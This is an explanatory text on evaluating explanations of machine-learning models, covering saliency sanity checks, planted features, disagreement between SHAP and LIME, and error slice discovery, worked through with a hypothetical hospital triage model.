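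Maps from plain gradients changed a great deal in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. A developer using one to look for faults would have seen a crisp outline of a bird whether the network was trained or random.

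With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several rounds of scrambling, so anyone judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values lost all resemblance to the original almost at once. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from a reference image, usually a black one, so the outline comes from the picture itself.

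Failing this test is a bad sign, but a method can pass without explaining anything, for example by using the network's weights to generate random dots. Whether a method fails also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed before, now highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. This suggests that the original result partly reflected the fact that ordinary photographs often have one obvious thing to highlight.

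### Planting a feature

It would be better to test explanations on a learner when we already know which features it uses. The simple way is to plant a clue in the training data, such as a small watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, and check whether attribution methods find it. But the network may ignore the watermark and rely on visible signs of the cancer instead.

Zhou and colleagues closed this loophole by keeping each original label with probability r and otherwise flipping it. A network using only the original content of the pictures could then expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is no better than chance when r = 0.5. They then altered the pictures to match the new labels, by adding a watermark or changing the blur, brightness, hue or noise in part of the image. Any network that does well on such data must be using the alteration.

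Researchers trained 100 networks to tell apart similar species of bird, and 70 of them were more than 95 per cent accurate. For those 70, almost all the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. When that region covered 40 per cent of the picture, SHAP, the best of five methods, put an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map. The methods were often better at showing that a network had responded to the presence of a watermark than to its absence. No method reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones people most need help finding.

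The same researchers tested *attention*, the weights that some language networks give to each word when they combine the words of a text. People often read these weights as a record of which words mattered. In a set of beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network learned to use the articles and was right over 97 per cent of the time. It gave them 8.6 per cent of its attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

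Even careful planting of objects in images shows only which region a network must have used, and the network may have used just part of that region. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, planted objects at the centre and edges of images and trained a network that reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. They therefore set the weights of their networks by hand instead of training them. One of these networks, with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, only counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour. Every coloured pixel counts equally, so the correct attribution is known exactly. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but marked some as evidence for the answer and others as evidence against it, even when they were neighbours of similar colour.

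They also made the network behave unpredictably when given an unfamiliar colour, a flaw that trained networks have with new inputs in general. Deletion tests then became unreliable, because the replacement pixels could trigger this behaviour.

A method that works on a hand-built network may still fail on a trained one, because the two may not be similar enough. Zhang and colleagues accept this and use their test only to catch bad methods. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar test as a routine precaution. Before explaining the real model, they would train one that must use a known feature and check whether the method finds it. The experiment with chocolate in the recipes, described earlier, tested methods that look inside a network in this way, because the researchers knew what training had put there.

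### Predicting what the learner will do

Someone who has a true explanation of a learner should be able to predict what it will do. In *forward simulation*, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, a person sees an input and the explanation, but not the learner, and guesses the learner's output. A language model could make the guess instead. If the explanation is itself a small program, such as a list of rules, researchers can run it on the same inputs as the learner and count how often the two agree.

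If we test an explanation by whether it helps people guess the model's output, the explanation can give away the answer. "The model noticed the hump" makes "camel" an easy guess, even if the model relied on something else. It is safer to ask people what the model would do in a new case, or if part of the input changed.

A false explanation can also predict perfectly. Take the doctor's favourite explanation from the start of this section, that the model treats asthma as a moderate danger, and turn it into a formula:

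score = 0.10 + 0.20 (if the patient is over 65) + 0.04 (if the patient has asthma)

| Group | Patients | True score | Score from the false formula | Decision from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or under, no asthma | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | send home |
| 65 or under, asthma | 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | send home |
| Over 65, no asthma | 400 | 0.30 | 0.30 | admit |
| Over 65, asthma | 100 | 0.22 | 0.34 | admit |

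The false formula predicts all thousand decisions correctly but gets the direction of asthma's effect wrong. You could find the error by comparing scores instead of decisions, or by changing the woman's record to show no asthma and seeing the real model's score rise. Otherwise the error might stay hidden until the hospital lowered its cut-off to 0.08. The real model would then send 100 young asthmatics home, while the false formula would predict that they are admitted.

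Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The two triage formulas contradict the assumption, since they make the same decisions but a good method should explain their scores differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions, and the attributions still differed. As with the formulas, this may reflect a difference between the models rather than a flaw in SHAP.

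### When two correct explanations differ

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) shows that an output may have several true feature explanations, although this section has so far assumed only one. This can happen even when the system is so simple that its workings are obvious. Camburu's invented program scores film reviews from −1 to 1. It gives 0.9 to any review that contains "very good". Otherwise, it gives 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 if it contains neither.

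The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. One way to explain the score is with Shapley values. Another is with a *minimal sufficient subset*, a set of words that produces the same score on its own but no longer does if any word is removed.

| Word | Shapley value | In the minimal sufficient subset? |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0.116 | yes |

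The Shapley values give "nice" about three times as much weight as "very", while the other method identifies "very" as necessary and "nice" as having no effect. Both are right. The program found "very good" and stopped before checking for "nice". But Shapley values average over versions of the review with words missing, and without "good" the program would fall back on "nice" and return 0.7. Camburu thinks the choice between the two methods depends on what the user wants to know.

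Each kind of answer also leaves something out. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which doesn't show that the program needed only "nice". Minimal sufficient subsets can omit features that cancel out. Another of Camburu's programs adds up scores for different aspects of a beer, and one review is positive about the appearance (1) and smell (0.6) but negative about the taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The words about appearance are enough to produce that total, so the explanation omits smell and taste, although the program counted both. The Shapley values include them, but the word "taste" gets only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for "smell", even though the program treats all three aspects alike.

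Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal. This data scientist would have trusted the prediction only if given the first explanation. But if the second explanation was true, it was sensible to distrust the model, and choosing the more plausible explanation would have hidden the problem.

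Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The researchers also measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes this result as median rank correlations below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

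Recent comparisons of SHAP and LIME suggest that the consistency of explanations depends on whether you look at which features they list, how they rank them, or what values they assign. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP's list. The paper advises against averaging the two lists, since the result would reflect neither. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested the effect of replacing patients' or customers' exact ages with age bands. Depending on the set-up, between 45 and 94 per cent of cases had a large change in their SHAP values with no change in the predicted class. The order of the features hardly changed. LIME had a more basic problem,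 as its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when Patel simply ran it again.

That last result is a defect, but many of the other disagreements are not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a conflict between two methods is informative only if both were computing the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering the inputs. A slope and a Shapley value measure different things, so we shouldn't expect them always to match. But this distinction doesn't help the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study much unless the software shows them what each number measures.

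### Are these explanations only rationalisations?

Some critics think the trouble goes deeper than imperfect tests. Methods such as LIME explain a complicated model by building a second, simpler one. Critics including Cynthia Rudin and Boris Babic suspect that the result is a *rationalisation*, an account presented as the learner's own reasons that does not describe what it used. Babic and colleagues call what people get from it "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of the argument:

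1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original.
2. It is not perfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.

It follows that such explanations don't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple model could copy a network perfectly, nobody would need the network. He rejects the third because it would also rule out a large part of science.

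The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that gas molecules do not interact. Real molecules do interact, and the law's predictions are only roughly right, but a student who learns it understands gases better than before. Similarly, one model helps explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by treating the sharing as a repeated game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but these assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

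Scientists call deliberate falsehoods of this kind *idealisations*. Fleisher argues that LIME uses similar ones. Its linear formula is simple enough to follow. LIME greys out patches of a picture that made no important difference, much as the gas law sets the interaction between molecules to zero. It also considers only small changes to the case, which are often the ones a loan applicant could make.

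This is a convincing answer to the third premise. A model can differ from its target, make some wrong predictions and still teach us something true about it. But the analogy also shows that we need to know when an idealisation is accurate. Physicists know this for the gas law, but someone reading a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how far from the case the straight line holds, or whether another run would give a different one. The false triage formula is also simple, and it matches every decision the real model makes. A manager could safely use it to predict how many beds the model would fill, but it would dangerously mislead a doctor deciding whether to trust the model with asthmatics.

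Fleisher concedes much of this. He says these explanations should meet the same standards as other scientific models, that many current uses may not, and that disagreement between methods and deliberate attempts to fool them are both reasons for concern. So his reply justifies explaining one model with another in general, but tests like those above are still needed to show whether a particular explanation is good. He also holds that someone refused a loan is owed the actual reason for the decision. If the bank blames a low income and the model used something else, the bank has failed the applicant, even if the same approximation might be useful to a developer.

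Rudin instead proposes using models that people can read directly, which she argues are often just as accurate. The triage model's formula, for example, shows exactly what the model used. But many models described as readable are only partly so. Attention weights are easy to read, but Madsen and colleagues explain that the network may already have mixed information from several words before it applies them, so a large weight at one position may reflect a word somewhere else. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want "inherently interpretable" models to face the same tests as any others.

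They also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given kind of model and task, or for a given group of similar cases, instead of whether it is faithful, yes or no. Any explanation simpler than the learner must be wrong somewhere, so a critic can always find a counterexample. By asking the narrower question, a hospital might find that it can rely on an attribution method for older patients but not for young asthmatics.

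## How can we explain where a learner errs, and check that explanation?

Someone who has read the triage model's formula knows which features it uses, but not how often it sends home a patient who needs to be admitted. To find that out, the hospital has to compare the model's decisions with the ground truth. It can then ask how often the model is wrong, which patients it is wrong about, and why, but these questions need different evidence. For example, the hospital may know that the model does badly with young asthmatics without knowing what causes the mistakes or how to prevent them.

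### From one error rate to a group of patients

The model makes the wrong decision for 160 of the thousand patients, an error rate of 16 per cent. A *confusion table* sorts the decisions by what the model decided and what it should have decided.

| | Needs hospital care | Does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 410 | 90 |
| Sent home | 70 | 430 |

This table is more useful than the single figure because it separates the 90 unnecessary admissions, which waste beds, from the 70 patients wrongly sent home, who may die. But *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) points out that single error scores and confusion tables both summarize overall performance and can hide important weaknesses. This table gives no sign of the problem with asthma, which we find when we count the errors in each group of patients.

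| Group | Patients | Wrong decisions | Error rate | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or under, no asthma | 400 | 40 | 10% | wrongly sent home |
| 65 or under, asthma | 100 | 30 | 30% | wrongly sent home |
| Over 65, no asthma | 400 | 80 | 20% | wrongly admitted |
| Over 65, asthma | 100 | 10 | 10% | wrongly admitted |

The younger asthmatics are an *error slice*, a describable group of cases in which the learner errs more often than elsewhere. The model errs on 30 per cent of them and on 14.4 per cent of everyone else (130 of 900). Looking at one feature at a time would have almost hidden this, because the error rate is 20 per cent for all asthmatics and 15 per cent for other patients, and a below-average 14 per cent for everyone aged 65 or under.

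The slice with the highest error rate may not contain the most errors. Half of the 160 wrong decisions concern older patients without asthma, all of them unnecessary admissions. If the hospital cares mainly about people wrongly sent home, it should look first at the younger asthmatics, who are a tenth of the patients but account for 30 of the 70 wrongly sent home (43 per cent).

All this was easy to calculate because the hospital's records have entries for age and asthma. A collection of photographs has no entry for "blurry" or "taken in snow", so much of the research on error slices is about finding groups that nobody has labelled.

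### Warnings and specification sheets

The simplest warning of a mistake is the learner's own low confidence. Many classifiers give a probability for each possible label, and a classifier that spreads its probability over many labels is more likely to be wrong. Developers can also train a second model to predict the failures of the first. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) introduced ALERT, which estimates how accurate a vision system is likely to be on a particular image. A self-driving car could use such a warning to skip an unreliable video frame. But the warning doesn't show a developer what the unreliable frames have in common.

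Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, wanted vision systems to come with a "specification sheet" that describes their failures in words. They tested the idea on a celebrity classifier that was right 55 per cent of the time and an animal species classifier that was right 40 per cent of the time. The images had labels for attributes such as blonde hair or living in forests.

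Their program first sorts the misclassified images into rough clusters. For each cluster, it fits a formula that uses as few attributes as possible to separate those mistakes from the images the classifier got right. It then moves each mistake to the cluster whose formula fits it best. It repeats these two steps until the clusters stop changing, which took fewer than four rounds on average. The attributes in each final formula become a line on the sheet. One line for the animal classifier covered animals that are slow and yellow.

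Two numbers show how well a description predicts mistakes. *Precision* is the share of the cases it picks out that are mistakes, and *recall* is the share of all mistakes that it picks out. For the triage model, the warning "65 or under, with asthma" has a precision of 30 per cent and a recall of 19 per cent (30 of 160). Picking patients at random would give a precision of 16 per cent. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the results for stricter and looser warnings into a single score. Bansal and colleagues' scores were as follows.

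| Method | Celebrities | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| One specification sheet, applied perfectly | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The classifier's own confidence | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 21 sheets and the classifier's confidence, combined | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the combined method predicted mistakes better than the classifier's confidence score, and for celebrities it clearly did. But the method used that score as one of its inputs, and nobody could apply 21 sheets by hand. A person could use the single sheet, but it predicted mistakes less well than the confidence score. Its advantage is that people can act on it. For example, a user who learns that the system fails in harsh light can retake the picture somewhere else.

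The researchers also asked people online whether images fitted the descriptions. The majority answer was right 85 per cent of the time for celebrities and 74 per cent for animals, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that people could understand the descriptions, but a description can be clear and still be wrong about where the classifier fails.

### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

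Bansal and colleagues could find only failures that their list of attributes could describe, and the features that matter may not be on any list. For instance, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet, and who therefore need the diagnosis most. The hospital's records may not mention drains.

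Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from this example. Their program uses CLIP, or a similar model, to turn each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. CLIP does the same for text, and it gives an image and a fitting description similar embeddings. Domino then sorts the cases into groups by choosing the groups that make this quantity as large as possible:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(f(xᵢ) | Sⱼ)^γ

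Here Sⱼ is a group, zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is its correct label and f(xᵢ) is the learner's output. The first two factors favour groups of similar images. The last two favour groups in which the learner makes the same kind of mistake, such as labelling pictures of empty sky as birds. A larger γ gives more weight to the mistakes and less to the similarity.

To name a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class, so that the name won't just be the class name, such as "bird". It then searches thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result.

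Names produced in this way can be nonsense. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, cite "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example from earlier work. Their method chooses the descriptions first and then looks for errors. A version of GPT compares pairs of images, proposes attributes on which they differ, such as lighting or background, and labels every image. The program then measures the learner's accuracy on each combination of labels. Every group therefore has a readable description, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. HiBug2 discards groups with fewer than 10 images, as well as those on which the learner does better than on the broader group they belong to. It still found about 500 error slices for CLIP.

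*GH-ESD* (2025) describes a system in which a language model suggests possible weaknesses before anyone looks for them. A second model that handles both images and text then finds the matching parts of the images, and a statistical check follows. The system works on separate objects within an image, so it can find failures that depend on an object's surroundings.

### When the answer key is wrong

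We calculate every error rate on the assumption that the labels are correct. Suppose the hospital's records list 30 of the younger asthmatics as needing hospital care, but 15 were in no danger and stayed overnight only because a doctor was cautious. The model's predictions that those 15 could go home were then correct. Its true error rate for younger asthmatics is 15 per cent, close to the 14.4 per cent for everyone else, so they are no longer an error slice.

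Wrong labels in the training data are a different problem, because they can teach the learner to make real mistakes. Either way, somebody has to find the wrong labels, which is hard when an example has more than one reasonable answer. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Careful readers often disagree about this, which doesn't mean that one of them is wrong.

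An earlier project asked four experts to label 500 pairs of sentences and explain their choices. The experts later reviewed the explanations, and a label counted as an error if they no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. EVADE uses language models to both write and review the explanations. A model writes explanations for each possible label and then scores each one from 0 to 1. EVADE treats a label as an error if all of its explanations score below a threshold. The scoring is essential because most of the models explained all three labels for every pair, while the experts explained an average of 1.76.

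The match with the experts was modest. In the best set-up, the experts had withdrawn 31 of the 100 labels that EVADE ranked most suspicious, compared with about 15 for random guessing. Smaller models did little better than guessing.

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the suspected errors produced better training data. They trained two small language models on the experts' labels and compared the models' predictions with the answers of 100 other people. Removing the labels that EVADE rejected raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.58 to as much as 0.64 for one model and from 0.62 to 0.68 for the other. Removing the labels that the experts had withdrawn lowered it. However, EVADE's removals mostly moved the predicted proportions of people choosing each answer further from the real ones. EVADE may therefore be better at finding labels that hinder training than at finding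 labels people would call mistakes.

### Why does the learner fail on these cases?

An accurate description of a slice can still give the wrong reason for the errors. The Waterbirds dataset, a standard test, contains images of land birds and water birds, and most land birds appear against land. A classifier trained on it makes many mistakes on land birds in front of water, so researchers usually blame the background.

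*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examined such errors in a *concept bottleneck model*. This kind of network first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then chooses a label from those predictions alone. A researcher can change one concept by hand and see whether the label changes. The model correctly labelled roughly 80 per cent of the land birds in front of water, so the background alone could not explain the errors. In one slice, the model had wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and about 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The combination of size and background led to the wrong label.

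The same method can reveal a different type of failure. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits, using data in which 90 per cent of the images containing two 1s were red. When the two 1s were not red, the model recognised both digits but still got the sum wrong, because that combination of concepts was rare in its training data. More examples of the digit 1 would probably not help much, but more examples of two 1s in other colours might.

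Programs that use a separate language model to name slices cannot make this distinction, because the language model has no access to how the learner works. For one group of misclassified photographs of women, Domino's best explanation was "man", and another program's was "native". However, Konforti and colleagues' method works only with concept bottleneck models and needs someone to supply a good list of concepts.

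Another approach is to look for the cause in the training data. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups mistakes by which training examples made the learner more likely to make them. Someone investigating the missed collapsed lungs might be shown the X-rays with chest drains that had most influenced those decisions, but would still have to notice the drains.

### Explaining errors in sales forecasts

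Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, used simple methods to forecast sales and was interested in more complex ones. Its analysts struggled to accept a model they did not understand, particularly when a forecast was badly wrong. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) set out to explain these large errors.

They trained a model on data from 2010 to 2013 to predict a store's monthly sales from 45 features, including advertising costs, floor space and staff hours. They tested it on 12,239 records from the next two years. The model accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in sales. An error ε counted as large if

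ε > Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of all errors are smaller than Q₁ and a quarter are larger than Q₃. About 4 per cent of the forecasts had errors this large.

The researchers first tried LIME, which estimates how much each feature mattered to a forecast. They report that advertising costs were among its top five features in 18.8 per cent of the cases with large errors and 18.7 per cent of the others. (These figures are probably shares of all the top-five places, because shares of cases would add up to 500 per cent across all features, and the published figures are far too small for that.) The other features showed the same pattern, so LIME's lists barely distinguished good forecasts from bad ones.

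LIME's explanation could still be correct, since the model may rely on advertising costs for every store. But LIME never receives the actual sales, so its explanation can't show which forecasts were bad.

Lucic and colleagues' method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions, does use the actual sales to explain each large error.

1. LIME picks the five features that mattered most to the forecast.
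2. For each of these features, the program finds the usual range of values among stores with reasonable forecasts and draws 10,000 random values from it.
3. It puts each value into the store's record in place of the real one and runs the model again.
4. It keeps the altered records for which the new forecast is close enough to the store's actual sales that the error is no longer large.
5. From these records it calculates a "reasonable range" for each feature, which is the average value plus or minus one standard deviation. It also reports whether the forecast rises or falls as the feature increases.

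In the paper's example, a store had 9,628 contract hours, above the reasonable range of 4,140 to 6,565. Its advertising costs, transactions, staff numbers and floor space were also above their ranges. An analyst would probably conclude that the model erred on this store because the store was unusually large and busy.

The method assumes that large errors come from unusual feature values, and the data support this only in part. All five features were outside their ranges in 48 per cent of the cases with large errors, but also in 24 per cent of the others. Because large errors are rare, most forecasts with five unusual values are still reasonable. Out of 10,000 forecasts, we would expect 400 large errors and 9,600 reasonable forecasts, and five unusual values would appear in 192 of the large errors and 2,304 of the reasonable forecasts. A store with five unusual values would have about an 8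 per cent chance of a large error, compared with an average of 4 per cent.

The reasonable ranges are also easy to mistake for the range of stores on which the model is reliable. They show only which inputs would have brought this forecast close to the real store's sales, because step 4 compares the forecast for an altered store with those sales. A store with half the floor space would presumably sell less, so its forecast could match the real store's sales and still be wrong for a store of that size.

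Seventy-five people from the company and the University of Amsterdam took part in a study of these explanations. All saw a graph of predicted and actual sales. The 44 people in the treatment group then saw store records with explanations. They answered two questions about whether a forecast would have a large error, and 84.1 per cent of the answers to each were correct. In a third question, they had to say how the inputs would need to change to make a forecast reasonable, and 75 per cent were correct. The researchers showed the 31 people in the control group no explanations and asked them only whether they had enough information to tell why an error had occurred, because earlier testers had found the other questions confusing without an explanation.

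Afterwards, people who had seen the explanations were significantly more likely than the control group to agree that they understood why the model made large errors. They were no more likely to trust the model, support its use or think its outputs mostly reasonable. Someone who learns when a model fails has no obvious reason to trust it more, so this is not necessarily a fault in the explanations. Within the treatment group, the university participants were more willing than the company's staff to trust and use the model.

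The study shows that people could use the explanations, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were true. Participants could answer the first two questions by checking whether the values in a table fell inside the ranges next to them. Lucic and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no other method of explaining forecast errors to compare with theirs, and that they recruited the two groups at different times. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) presents the study as an attempt to design and evaluate an explanation for one real use, which most research on explanations had not done.

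### The danger of searching many groups

Suppose the triage model's true error rate were 16 per cent for every kind of patient, so that there were no error slices to find. A program searches 200 groups of 20 patients each and reports every group in which the model made at least six mistakes, an error rate of 30 per cent or more. For any one group, the chance of this is

P(6 or more errors) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.16ᵏ · 0.84²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.087

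where the sum runs from k = 6 to 20. The program would therefore report about 17 error slices, none of them real. Each would come with a description, and a doctor could probably think of a medical reason for several of them.

Small groups make this worse. With 10 patients in each group, the smallest size HiBug2 allows, about one group in five would have an error rate of 30 per cent or more by chance. With 100 patients, the chance of 30 or more errors is only about 1 in 3,000, so the slice of younger asthmatics would be hard to dismiss as luck even if it came from a search of 200 groups.

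*FailureAtlas* (2025) reports a search of 1,040,415 combinations of objects and attributes for one image generator, of which 439,942 qualified as error slices. Even if all of them are real, the list is too long for anyone to read.

A search also tends to produce descriptions with unnecessary conditions, because each added condition makes the group smaller and its error rate more variable. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a test of language models in which a search program found a group of questions with two properties and an error rate of 88 per cent. Adding a third property raised the rate to 95 per cent. The paper treats such groups as candidates and warns that a long list of conditions is not evidence that each one helps to explain the errors.

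The hospital can check the slices by measuring their error rates again on new patients. If it tested each of the 17 false slices on 20 new patients, only one or two would again have an error rate of 30 per cent or more. But with only 20 patients per slice, it would also miss a slice whose true error rate is 30 per cent about four times in ten, so it would need more patients.

These cases must be separate from the training data and the data used in the search. Training data are unsuitable because modern networks often fit them almost perfectly and make few mistakes on them, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains. The search data are also unsuitable, because the program chose the slice for its high error rate in them.

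### Planting slices and looking for them

Fresh data can expose false slices but can't reveal the ones a program has missed. To measure how often it misses them, researchers create weaknesses on purpose and see whether the program finds them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, one type of case was rare in the training data. In others, the correct label was correlated with something irrelevant, or many labels for one type of case were wrong. Domino found the planted slice in 36 per cent of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, its top-ranked name for the slice was correct in 35 to 41 per cent of the tests, depending on the type of weakness.

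A learner can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a program would get no credit for finding one. The researchers therefore included artificial models whose other errors were random. When the weakness came from an irrelevant correlation, simply sorting cases into the cells of a confusion table worked better than Domino's more complex way of grouping them.

Domino missed most of the planted slices, so a short list of findings doesn't prove that a model has few weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn about this false sense of security and recommend also running ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

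The results also depend on the choice of score. Many of these studies count how many of the ten cases a program considers most typical of its slice belong to the planted group. In Konforti and colleagues' tests on concept bottleneck models, CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1, Domino between 0.41 and 0.86, and HiBug2 between 0.20 and 0.60. This score can overstate how well the whole slice matches the planted group. In one of the Waterbirds tests, 72 per cent of Domino's top ten belonged to the planted groups, compared with only 17 per cent of its slices as a whole.

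### What people conclude from a slice

Usually a person has to look at a slice and decide what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the conclusions people reach are true. They used a network that detects objects in everyday photographs, without planting any weaknesses in it. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 images and described a group on which they thought the network did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the network's mistakes.

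The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description (of 20) |
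|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. PlaneSpot and Domino were equally good by the standard in the last column, which is whether one description fitted most of a slice's images. Researchers had often judged slices this way, but the number of images that fitted a description had almost no relationship to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 per cent of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two programs' slices in general.

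Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs look for mistakes. Suppose a network recognises stop signs in snow as well as it does anywhere else. A program could still collect 20 snowy pictures that the network got wrong. "Stop signs in snow" would describe the set perfectly, but the conclusion that snow makes errors more likely would be false. Testing that conclusion requires all the snowy pictures, or a fair sample of them.

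People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each slice. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30 per cent of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

Later tools try to combine finding errors with checking the explanations for them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) introduces SemSlicer, which looks for every case that fits a description, including those the learner got right. The paper recommends using automatic discovery to suggest hypotheses and these complete groups to test them. *VibE* (2025) calls for a statistical check before developers act on a suspected cause. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether cases belong to a suspected group, and the program uses the answers to choose which cases to ask about next. *Divisi* (2025) lets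 people search for groups themselves. In its user study, participants looked for airline customers whose satisfaction a model predicted badly, and the researchers asked them why they had focused on particular groups.

### Does the repair work?

If a developer has correctly identified why a learner fails, fixing the cause should reduce the errors. HiBug2's repair step searches a pool of new images for ones that match the worst slices and adds them to the training data. Chen and colleagues report that this improves models more than earlier methods. But extra training data often help whatever they contain, so a fair test also needs a model trained on the same number of new images chosen at random. The test should also measure errors outside the slice, since Johnson and colleagues note that trying to improve a model for one group can make it worse for others.

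The triage model shows how a convincing explanation of errors can fail this test. Its formula subtracts 0.08 for asthma, but this negative weight doesn't cause the errors. Asthma never changes a decision in this model, so all 160 errors would remain if the hospital set the weight to zero. The weight seems an obvious cause because the model does worst with younger asthmatics, and asthmatics need hospital care more often than other patients.

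Raising the weight to +0.05 would lift the younger asthmatics to the cut-off of 0.15, so the hospital would admit them. It would then admit the 30 who need care but also 70 who do not, and total errors would rise from 160 to 200. The change is worthwhile if wrongly sending a patient home is more than 2⅓ times as bad as an unnecessary admission.

No rule based only on age and asthma can make fewer than 160 errors. Most patients in both younger groups can safely go home and most in both older groups need a bed, and the model already makes the decision that is right for most patients in each group. To make fewer errors, the hospital needs other information, such as blood oxygen, that distinguishes the 30 younger asthmatics who are in danger from the 70 who are not.

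## What does it mean to justify an output with features the learner never used?

The triage model never receives a patient's blood oxygen, but a nurse can measure it. Suppose the reading is normal for 20 per cent of the patients who need hospital care and for 80 per cent of those who do not, whatever their age and whether or not they have asthma. Of the 100 asthmatics aged 65 or under, 30 need care and 70 do not, so the readings divide them like this:

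| Blood oxygen | Need hospital care | Do not need it | Chance of needing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 56 | 10% |
| Low | 24 | 14 | 63% |

The model sends all 100 home. The 40-year-old woman has a normal reading, which is a reason to accept the model's output because it lowers her chance of needing care from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent (6 of 62). A low reading would have raised her chance to about 63 per cent (24 of 38) and defeated the output, meaning that anyone who knew it would have had better reason to reject the output than to accept it.

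This justification combines a fact about the woman with general knowledge of how common normal readings are among patients who do and don't need care. The same reading would not justify sending home a patient over 65 with asthma. Nine in ten of those patients need care, and a normal reading lowers the chance only to 69 per cent. A justification can also mislead by leaving out a relevant fact. Only 4 per cent of all patients aged 65 or under with normal readings need care, but quoting that figure to the woman would ignore her asthma and make her risk seem lower than it is.

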